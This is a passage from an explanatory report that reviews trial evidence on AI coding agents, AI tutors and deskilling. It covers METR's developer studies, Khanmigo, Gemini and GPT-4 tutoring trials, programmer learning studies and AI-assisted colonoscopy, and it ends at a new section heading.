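In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with newer tools. Developers were starting to use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which keep working until a task is done. METR collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Ten had taken part in the earlier trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR again randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task.

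| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later experiment, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later experiment, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither later result is distinguishable from zero. But the change from +19% to −18% is about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, which chance would not easily produce. However, six of the original developers are missing from the −18% estimate, and those who returned may differ from those who did not.

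The small saving among new developers is a little surprising. This group included people on smaller and newer projects, so it should have benefited more than the returning developers if large, familiar projects were the main reason for the earlier slowdown. Its estimated saving is lower, though the intervals overlap too much to establish a real difference. *How much does AI impact development speed?*, the Google trial, found that engineers who spent more hours a day on coding were faster with AI, which complicates the idea that AI mainly helps people with less practice.

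METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding up developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls these data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The main problem is a selection effect, a distortion caused by differences between the people or tasks in a study and those left out. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

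METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept slow work. This makes it hard to tell how much of the refusal was due to the value of AI and how much to the lower pay, though METR attributes most of it to developers' higher expectations of AI.

Some participants did not finish the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest of these tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is. Agents also made time harder to measure. Developers often started another task while an agent worked, and some found it difficult to report how long each task had taken. Developers will understate the benefit of AI if they count the agent's running time as their own, and overstate it if they leave out the time they spent checking on the agent.

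### How withheld tasks hide a gain

A small invented example shows why holding back tasks matters so much. A developer has ten tasks, each of which would take an hour without AI:

| Kind of task | Number | Minutes each without AI | Minutes each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fix in familiar code | 6 | 60 | 63 |
| Ordinary new feature | 2 | 60 | 48 |
| Repetitive job that suits AI | 2 | 60 | 15 |

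Together, the ten tasks take 600 minutes without AI and 504 with it, a saving of 16%. Suppose the developer is unwilling to do the two repetitive jobs by hand and leaves them out of the study. The remaining eight take 480 minutes without AI and 474 with it, a saving of about 1%. Randomization ensures a fair comparison for those eight, but it cannot recover the effect on the other two. Recruiting more developers who behave in the same way would make the 1% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 16%.

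The bias is smaller if most people submit everything. If 40% of developers held back their two repetitive jobs and the other 60% submitted all ten, the study would find a saving of about 11% instead of 16%. METR similarly argues that the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. However, a single missing task can matter a lot if it is long. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and one that AI shortens from 20 hours to two. The total falls from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%, but the study would find no saving if the developer withheld the long task.

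In both examples, the developer knows which tasks AI helps most. Real developers withhold the tasks on which they *expect* AI to help, and those in the first trial greatly overestimated how much it would. If their expectations were unrelated to the actual savings, withholding tasks would not bias the result. The evidence suggests that developers expect too much but still rank tasks in roughly the right order. In the first trial, the slowdown disappeared on the tasks for which developers had predicted the largest savings.

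The later data suggest the same. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed them and found a time saving of 6% across all developers. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This difference is probably exaggerated, because TFD tried several cut-offs and preferred one that produced a larger difference. The highest estimate for any single developer was 25%. TFD arrived at an overall saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the best results in the data. These assumptions are deliberately generous and are meant to illustrate how far selection might matter. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld *some* tasks, so the share of missing tasks may be much smaller.

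For these reasons, METR thinks its later estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers. The bound applies to time but may not apply to the value of the work. Some developers said they now chose different kinds of tasks because agents were good at them. A developer who saves 18 hours on a task that was hardly worth doing gains less than 18 hours' worth of useful work.

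METR's options for a better experiment all involve trade-offs. Higher pay and a shorter, more intensive study could persuade developers to submit all their work, but would cost more. Setting a fixed task would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the task might not resemble their real work. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but keen users would have even more reason to refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise. METR also plans to use surveys and transcripts of AI use, which do not require anyone to give up AI but provide no randomized comparison.

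## When the tool is available but little used: AI tutoring

METR found that some programmers were unwilling to work without AI, but many schoolchildren with access to an AI tutor rarely use it. So a tutor that teaches well in a controlled study can make little difference in a school.

One of the most striking results for AI tutoring comes from a physics course at Harvard. According to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues randomly divided 194 students into two groups in autumn 2023. One group went to class while the other learned the same topic at home with an AI tutor, and the following week the groups swapped. On a short test straight after the lesson, students averaged 4.4 points with the AI tutor and 3.6 with the class. They gained about twice as much from the AI lesson, which implies they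 averaged around 2.8 beforehand. The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students work through problems together with feedback from the lecturer, and the department had refined the course over many years.

The researchers closely controlled how students used the tutor. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that Kestin gave the tutor the correct solutions and told it to reveal only one step at a time. Students used it at scheduled times, supervised over Zoom. The trial therefore measures how much students learn when they spend a whole lesson with this tutor, but not how many would keep using it on their own, and in schools that number is often low.

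### From users to everyone offered the tool

The effect of assignment, which Noy and Zhang measured for ChatGPT, depends on how many people use the tool:

effect of assignment = share who use the tool × average effect on users

Suppose an AI tutor raises the test scores of pupils who use it by 0.30 SD. If one pupil in five uses it, the average across all pupils with access rises by 0.06 SD. A school would see the same 0.06 SD if every pupil used a much weaker tutor, so researchers need to measure use as well as test scores.

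The formula assumes that access makes no difference to pupils who do not use the tutor. This may be false, for example if teachers give those pupils the attention that the tutor's users no longer need. Part of the school's gain then comes from non-users, and dividing the whole gain by the share of users overstates the tutor's effect on its users. The formula also assumes that nobody in the comparison group has the tutor.

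Students can also use the tutor for different amounts of time. If each hour helps about equally, the effect of assigning the tutor is the average number of extra hours of use multiplied by the effect per hour.

### Two years in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested the AI tutor Khanmigo in ordinary schools for two years. Khan Academy added this chatbot to its online lessons and exercises in 2023. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and withholds answers, partly because unrestricted chatbots can harm learning.

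At 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, pupils who were behind in maths already attended daily small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, its AI tutor. The other grades continued with teacher-led practice and, in 14 of the 18 schools, other maths software without an AI tutor. Pupils in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for an average of 30 minutes a week, well below the scheduled time, because schools often shortened or cancelled sessions.

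Assignment raised maths scores by 0.02 SD in the first school year and 0.08 SD in the second. The combined estimate is 0.06 SD per school year, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.13. For the second year alone, the interval runs from just above zero to 0.16. Practice time rose between the two years, but the difference between their results could easily be due to chance.

The second year also gives a real example of the formula. Pupils left the remedial programme when their maths improved enough but stayed in the analysis. On average, pupils in the chosen grades spent 61% of their terms in the programme. Dividing the effect of assignment, 0.084 SD, by 0.61 gives about 0.14 SD for a full year of participation.

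Oreopoulos and Low got this larger number, 0.14 SD, by rescaling the average for all pupils. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers it, and in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* he describes it as the result for pupils who stayed in the programme all year. The researchers did not compare those pupils separately. Doing so would have made a successful programme look worse than it is, because pupils leave by doing well and the programme loses those it has helped most. The rescaling assumes that pupils get no further benefit once they leave, so 0.14 SD is too high if they keep some of what they gained.

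Khan has a stronger point about the comparison group. Most of the schools were already using maths software, so the trial measured how much Khan Academy added to existing practice. A comparison with students who got no extra practice would probably have shown a larger effect.

The effects of 0.08 and 0.14 SD include any benefit from practising on Khan Academy, which taking part required whether or not a pupil ever wrote to Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low compare their result with estimates by Eames and colleagues for Khan Academy without the AI tutor. Those estimates are 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 SD in classrooms where pupils mastered new skills most efficiently. In the second year, pupils in the chosen grades practised for 10.8 hours on average. At those rates, that would raise scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD, so practice alone could account for the 0.084 SD in Tennessee.

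This comparison is only suggestive, because Eames and colleagues did not assign practice time at random and the Tennessee estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the chatbot doubled the benefit of practice. The records of how pupils used Khanmigo are better evidence that it contributed little.

### What pupils did with the chatbot

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 pupils' messages to Khanmigo with their exercises. Of these pupils, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil sent it nothing on two-thirds of the days they practised, and contacted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

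Only 14.5% of pupils' messages to Khanmigo contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Another 39% were bare answers to its questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. The rest included replies such as "idk", requests for the answer and one request for an essay about the history of pizza. The bare answers do not prove that pupils were indifferent, since Khanmigo's questions invite such answers.

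A hypothetical example shows how little this pattern of use could add. Suppose that practice without the chatbot adds 0.07 SD a year, that pupils do all of that learning in sessions where they make a mistake, and that consulting Khanmigo doubles what they learn in a session. If they consult it in 17% of those sessions, it adds 17% of 0.07, or 0.012 SD. The standard error of the second-year estimate was 0.041 SD, so the trial could not have detected the gain from even a tutor this effective.

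Many of the usual obstacles to using the tool were absent. Pupils had free access to Khanmigo on the same screen as their exercises, during compulsory sessions with a teacher present. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but pupils did not write to Khanmigo detectably more often. They still had to decide to ask for help and work out what to ask.

Khan told Chalkbeat that the tutor had been a "non-event" for most students. After the trial ended, Khan Academy redesigned its software to make Khanmigo part of the exercises. The Tennessee trial tested an optional chatbot that sat alongside the exercises, so its results may not apply to the new version.

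### Children who never logged on

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower use in two randomized trials of an AI reading tutor for younger children. All 355 children had access to the tutor, and their schools or after-school programmes were supposed to provide at least two half-hour sessions a week. The researchers also randomly assigned some children a human helper, who encouraged them and dealt with technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers were programme staff in one district and older pupils in the other.

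| | After-school district | In-school district |
|---|---|---|
| Children without a helper who ever used the tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Their average use, counting all children and weeks | 2.2 minutes a week | 5.2 minutes a week |
| Their average use in weeks when they logged on | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Extra use with a human helper | 1.0 minute a week | 4.4 minutes a week |
| Change in reading scores with a helper | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

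The tutor's provider expects academic benefits to begin at about 30 minutes of use a week. Children fell short of that mostly because there were weeks when they did not log on at all. The trials lasted 14 to 31 weeks, depending on the site, but children without a helper used the tutor in only about four weeks.

The helpers increased use even though check-ins and discussions took up almost half of each session. Children with a helper also read 71% to 80% more stories. However, the increase in minutes at the after-school sites was not quite distinguishable from zero, and neither were the changes in reading scores in either district.

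These trials cannot show whether the AI tutor teaches reading well. Every child had access to it, so there was no comparison group without AI. The helpers also added very little practice, about 22 minutes over the whole study in one district and 98 in the other. Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out." If an hour with the reading tutor raised scores as much as an hour of maths practice did in Tennessee, even 98 minutes would raise them by only about 0.01 SD.

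Among children without a helper, those who used the tutor tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education. This limits how well a school can use the formula to predict the effect of wider use. If half of the pupils use a tutor and gain 0.20 SD, the average effect across all pupils assigned to it is 0.10 SD, but the other half might gain less if they used it, leaving the average below 0.20 SD. Oreopoulos and Low cite evidence that weaker pupils learn less per hour on Khan Academy. They also note that the most impressive results for educational software often come from a small minority of heavy users, which Laurence Holt has called the "5 percent problem".

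### When the conversation is part of the lesson

Pupils used AI far more in a trial in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, covers 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools. The researchers randomly chose half the classes in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions and rarely gives solutions.

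Teachers were asked to use Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. They introduced the topic, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs on a shared device, and then led a class discussion. They also prepared opening prompts for pupils to type. A monitor at each school charged the devices and fixed technical problems. Teachers in both groups had attended the same day of training, so training alone cannot explain a difference between the groups.

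Assignment to Gemini raised maths scores by 0.258 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.488. That is enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The researchers equate it with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This figure is large for eight weeks because the conversion assumes that pupils in those countries normally progress by only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year.

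In the Gemini classes, 69% of pupils reached the intended 12 hours. Dividing 0.258 SD by 0.69 gives 0.37 SD, close to the published estimate of 0.38 SD for completing 12 hours. This calculation is right only if pupils who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing. A pupil with 11 hours almost certainly gained something, so 0.38 SD is probably too high.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) contrasts the 69% with the 5% typical of voluntary educational software. But these pupils used Gemini because their teachers built lessons around it, and the researchers calculated hours of use from attendance records. The 69% is therefore good evidence that schools can deliver such lessons, but weak evidence that pupils would choose to use Gemini on their own.

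The learning result also needs confirmation. Without an adjustment for earlier maths scores, the effect is 0.216 SD and not distinguishable from zero. Adjusting makes sense, though, because the Gemini classes started slightly behind. The estimated effect was about 0.35 SD in grade 8 but slightly negative in grade 7. Google plans similar trials in other countries, which should show whether the average effect replicates.

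In a smaller trial at five British secondary schools, pupils did not have to ask for help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, followed 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When pupils in the tutoring group answered a question wrongly, a human tutor opened a chat with them. Pupils in a separate group received only pre-written hints. In a random selection of the chats, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted the messages under the tutor's supervision. Tutors approved 76% of the drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed.

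After a chat with supervised AI, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a written hint. The advantage over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval of −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points. This suggests that AI can help about as much as a human tutor once a conversation is under way and a person is supervising it. The trial did not test AI without supervision or measure learning over a longer period. Tutors most often edited the AI's drafts to adjust the pace so that repeated questions did not exasperate the pupil, and Khanmigo had no supervisor to do this.

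AI tools that assist human tutors also avoid the problem of pupils who do not seek help. The National Student Support Accelerator, a research group at Stanford, considers such tools the most successful use of AI in tutoring so far. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial in which giving tutors AI suggestions raised the share of pupils who mastered a topic by four percentage points.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes another experiment in Hamilton County, which tested an AI tutor that steps in by itself. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils practised maths on the same software and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI help. Pupils with AI worked more slowly but more accurately, and were more likely to correct a mistake on the next attempt. In a test one week later, the benefit was small and imprecisely estimated, according to Oreopoulos and Low. FutureEd reports that pupils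 used the software for only one 50-minute session, and that they learned slightly more when it combined AI help with a requirement to answer correctly three times in a row after a mistake. One session is too short to show what a year of such tutoring would do, but the experiment suggests that getting pupils to use AI does not guarantee large gains.

### Which differences could explain the results

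The trials differ in several ways at once:

| Trial | How pupils came to use the AI | Comparison group | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | Supervised lesson with the tutor | Active-learning class | Straight after the lesson |
| Tennessee maths | Pupils chose when to write to it | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | General maths test each term |
| Two reading trials | Pupils logged on during set sessions | Same AI tutor, no human helper | General reading test at the end of the year |
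| Sierra Leone maths | Teacher-led work in pairs | Ordinary maths lessons | Half on topics from the trial period |
| British maths | Tutor opened a chat after a mistake | Human tutor alone, or written hints | First question on the next topic |

Chance could account for much of the difference between the Sierra Leone and Tennessee results. The effect in Sierra Leone was 0.17 SD larger than the second-year effect in Tennessee, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.12 SD, so two trials of equally effective programmes could produce a gap this large.

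If the gap is real, hours of use explain only part of it. The Gemini classes averaged about 15 hours, 1.4 times as many as the pupils in Tennessee, but the effect was about three times as large, so the gain per hour was about 2.2 times as large. Part of this difference comes from how the effects were scaled. Oreopoulos and Low divided the Tennessee gain by the SD of all pupils in the schools, whose scores vary more than those of pupils in remedial maths. Dividing by the SD of the remedial comparison group raises the Tennessee effect to 0.116 SD and lowers the per-hour ratio to about 1.6. This ratio is still rough, because the researchers in Sierra Leone standardised scores differently and counted whole lessons as hours of use.

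All of the trials set time aside for the tutor, so scheduled time cannot explain the pattern by itself. Scheduling does seem to help, because Khan Academy gets very little use where schools merely make it available. But in Tennessee it led to regular practice with little conversation, and in the reading trials many children did not use the tutor even during the scheduled time.

The more successful trials made the conversation with the tutor part of the activity, so pupils did not have to start it themselves. This is a plausible reason for their larger effects, but no trial randomly varied this feature while keeping the teaching, test and pupils the same. Pupils in Tennessee used Khanmigo too little for it to have contributed much, but more use might not have produced a large effect.

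The evidence on teachers is also incomplete. Robinson and colleagues randomly assigned human support and found that it increased use, but their helpers did not teach. In Sierra Leone, teachers designed and led every Gemini lesson, so the trial measured only the combined effect of the teachers, the chatbot, the devices and the work in pairs, which was 0.258 SD.

Pupils' earlier attainment may matter more. In Sierra Leone, the estimated gain was 0.25 SD for a pupil who started with an average score and only about 0.06 SD for one who started a full SD lower. The Tennessee trial included only pupils who were behind. They started about 0.7 SD below their schools' average, which could explain some of the trial's smaller effect. But pupils with low scores may also differ in reading skill, attendance or motivation, so earlier attainment itself may not be the cause. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear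 differences by earlier attainment within their trial, although they could have detected only large ones.

The comparison groups probably matter too. An AI tutor may have more room to improve results when it replaces some ordinary lessons in schools short of qualified teachers than when it replaces other maths software, as in Tennessee. But a tutor can have a large effect even when compared with good teaching, since the one at Harvard outperformed a carefully taught class.

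That trial tested students on what they had just studied, which usually produces larger effects than a general test months later. Half of the Sierra Leone test covered topics from the trial period, though both groups followed the same curriculum. The Tennessee test was broader, but Khan Academy also used the scores to choose each pupil's exercises, which may have favoured pupils who practised on the platform. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from the state's annual maths test, which Khan Academy doesn't use to choose exercises.

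## Better performance with the tool, less skill without it

An AI tutor has little effect on pupils who hardly use it, but if they use it for every exercise, it may do the work they would have learned from. Their marks then reflect the AI's ability as well as their own, and only a test without AI shows what they can do themselves. On that test, the gain they showed with AI may persist, disappear or turn into a loss. Researchers who test pupils only while they have the tool can't tell which of these has happened.

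### A maths tutor with and without safeguards

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) measured performance with and without AI among nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Each of about 50 classes had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without devices. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades.

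The school had assigned students to its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three kinds of practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. The second also had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat window that worked much like ChatGPT and usually gave students the solution if they asked. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also supplied the correct solution to each problem for the instructions, along with common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them.

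| Kind of practice | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Change with GPT Base | +13.7 points (48% higher) | −5.4 points (17% lower) |
| Change with GPT Tutor | +36.1 points (127% higher) | −0.4 points (1% lower) |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 0.48 standard deviations and lowered exam scores by 0.19. Based on the standard error, the exam loss was between roughly 1 and 10 points. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but showed no sign of improving scores on the exam in the same session. Its safeguards prevented most or all of the harm but did not measurably improve learning.

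Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the right answers and withheld them from pupils. Bastani and colleagues think that withholding the answers mattered more. When they repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. If its faulty reasoning had misled pupils, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong, but the researchers found no evidence of this. Pupils were probably copying its answers instead. Their most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and its arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as its errors of logic did, although pupils who were reading the solutions should have caught more of the slips.

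A more accurate model would have made the practice results look even better. The researchers' estimates imply that GPT Base would have raised practice scores by about 36 points on problems GPT-4 never got wrong, as much as GPT Tutor did. For the same problems, they estimate a loss of 3.5 points on the exam, which could be due to chance.

Like the developers in the METR trial, the pupils misjudged the effect of AI. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam. The pupils' trial cannot show how long the loss lasted, because each exam came straight after the practice.

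### Exams with and without AI

Maier and colleagues also pooled ten studies of learning in programming courses, with 1,069 participants, that compared exam scores after teaching with and without generative AI. The average effect was 0.14 SD in favour of AI, but the 95% confidence interval was −0.18 to 0.47, so the effect is not distinguishable from zero.

This average mixes two different measurements. In three of the studies, students in the AI group could still use AI during the exam, and the average effect was 0.76 SD. In the other seven, no one could use AI during the exam, and the average effect was −0.06 SD. The first figure is close to the 0.73 SD average for productivity in laboratories, and both largely measure how well people perform with the tool. Only the second figure measures what students learned. Its interval runs from −0.36 to 0.24, so the true effect could be a loss like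 the one in Turkey or a modest gain. The evidence is also weak, since six of the ten studies were not proper experiments.

Some students do learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group was allowed to use any AI tool, and about 70% of its members did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher than the others. A week later, they were still 0.21 SD ahead on a second test and wrote better essays without AI.

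The kind of work may explain why these students gained and the Turkish pupils did not. The pupils were practising methods that a teacher had just demonstrated, and they could learn little from a problem that GPT-4 solved for them. The undergraduates had to find and understand new information, and over half of those with access to AI asked it to explain concepts. Those with access also spent less of their time writing, and more of it reading and searching, than the comparison group did.

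Undergraduates who had ChatGPT write for them submitted better essays at first but had no advantage a week later. They were only about seven people, or 9% of the AI users. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes larger trials, with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI raised immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 SD. The loss was mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. People chose what to ask for in all of these studies, so those who asked for solutions may already have been less interested in learning. The Turkish trial is better evidence that the kind of help matters, because the researchers decided who could easily get full solutions.

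### Programmers learning on the job

Professionals often have to learn something new while finishing a job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

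The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, an effect size of 0.74 SD. The paper gives the difference as 17%, although 4.15 points is about 15% of the total. The programmers with AI were not clearly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. But everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

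The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. This is awkward for employers, because programmers need this skill to check AI-written code.

Screen recordings suggest that programmers can learn while using AI without taking much longer. Four programmers who left all the coding to the AI finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The comparison is only suggestive because the groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of learning with coding agents, which require less thought from the user, but they did not test any.

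*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a clearer trade-off between speed and learning. On one task, students with AI took 5.9 minutes on average and those without it took 11.4, making the AI group about 1.9 times as fast. The students with AI then scored lower on two retention quizzes, one straight after the session and one later. In the first quiz, 48% of them accurately recalled a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of those without it. However, people naturally remember more of what they typed themselves, and recalling a line does not directly measure the ability to program.

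Comparisons between people who chose to use AI and people who did not are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who had never asked solved 3.86. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help.

Other evidence from skilled people is more encouraging. Contractor and Reyes cite signs of lasting learning among the customer-support agents whom Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied. They also cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers did not. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Among those who started competing in the AI era, larger changes in practice style of a kind the study links to AI were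 associated with higher team scores in a contest that bans AI. The study was observational, so stronger competitors may have changed their practice more.

### Experienced doctors on days without AI

Experts might also lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

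*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once introduced, the AI was on only on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI arrived with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

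The centres used AI on randomly chosen days, but the drop in detection comes from comparing examinations before and after AI was introduced, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no data on inspection time. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as would happen if their earlier rates had been unusually high by chance.

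The examinations *with* AI are another reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. If the doctors had only become worse at working unaided, AI should have made up for at least some of the loss, and in earlier trials it had raised detection well above the usual level. A change in patients or workload would have lowered both rates. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence.

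The doctors also had little time to lose a skill they had practised for an average of 27.6 years. After leaving out an initial period, the researchers included 734 examinations with AI, or about 39 per doctor. A change in attention seems more likely than a loss of ability. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI to look for growths. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their effort to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues said their study offers hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

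A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
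|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their rate without AI looks higher at the end than at the start, mainly because three doctors with below-average rates did few of the last examinations. Adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the two rates were about the same, so there was no sign that these doctors had kept the gain or lost skill. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed.

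The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish study also counted adenomas of any size, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change there either. If the doctors did become less attentive, they may mainly have missed small growths, many of which the Norwegian measure excludes. A large study at one Japanese centre, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), also found no decline in adenoma detection in examinations without AI over nearly three years. Together, the three studies make a large, general loss of skill unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

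Even a small loss of skill would distort randomized trials in which the same doctors work both with and without AI. In Poland, after AI was introduced, the detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with AI than without it, but still 3.1 points lower than before the introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because their comparison groups included doctors who had come to rely on it. METR's researchers had the same worry about testing programmers who use AI every day.

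### When the loss matters

Using AI can be worthwhile even if it reduces unaided skill. Few people regret that calculators have made them slower at long division, for example. If a person who never uses AI scores 100, an AI user would score 148 with the tool and 83 without it, based on the percentages for GPT Base in the Turkish trial. The AI user's average would be above 100 as long as the tool was available more than about 26% of the time.

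This calculation weights every task equally, which is often wrong. A pilot may need to fly by hand only rarely, but a failure then can be fatal. Bastani and colleagues note that US aviation authorities advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot for this reason. At school, the purpose of an exercise is usually to learn from it, so the 83 without the tool matters far more than the 148 with it.

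People also need skill when the tool is always available but sometimes wrong. If someone checks every answer, the share of wrong answers that get through is:

undetected errors = AI's error rate × share of its errors that the person misses

If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and a skilled checker misses one error in five, 1% of the answers are wrong and go unnoticed. If the checker loses skill and misses half of the errors, that share rises to 2.5%. With an AI that is wrong only 1% of the time, the same loss of skill raises the share from 0.2% to 0.5%, which is still below the skilled checker's 1% with the worse AI. A given loss of skill therefore does less harm when the AI is more reliable, unless people respond to the greater reliability by checking less or by using the AI for more dangerous work.

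Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals separately track doctors' results with and without AI and schedule regular practice with it switched off. If doctors practice on real patients instead of simulators, those patients miss any benefit the AI would have provided.

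## When a capable system meets ordinary users: medical advice and diagnosis

People need skill to catch an AI's errors, but they can also fail to benefit when it is right. They have to give it the relevant facts, understand its answer and act on it, and even a very accurate system helps little if they don't do all three. Medicine offers good evidence on this problem because researchers have measured how accurate language models are alone, how accurate people are when they use them and, in one large trial, what happened to the patients.

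### Members of the public with a chatbot

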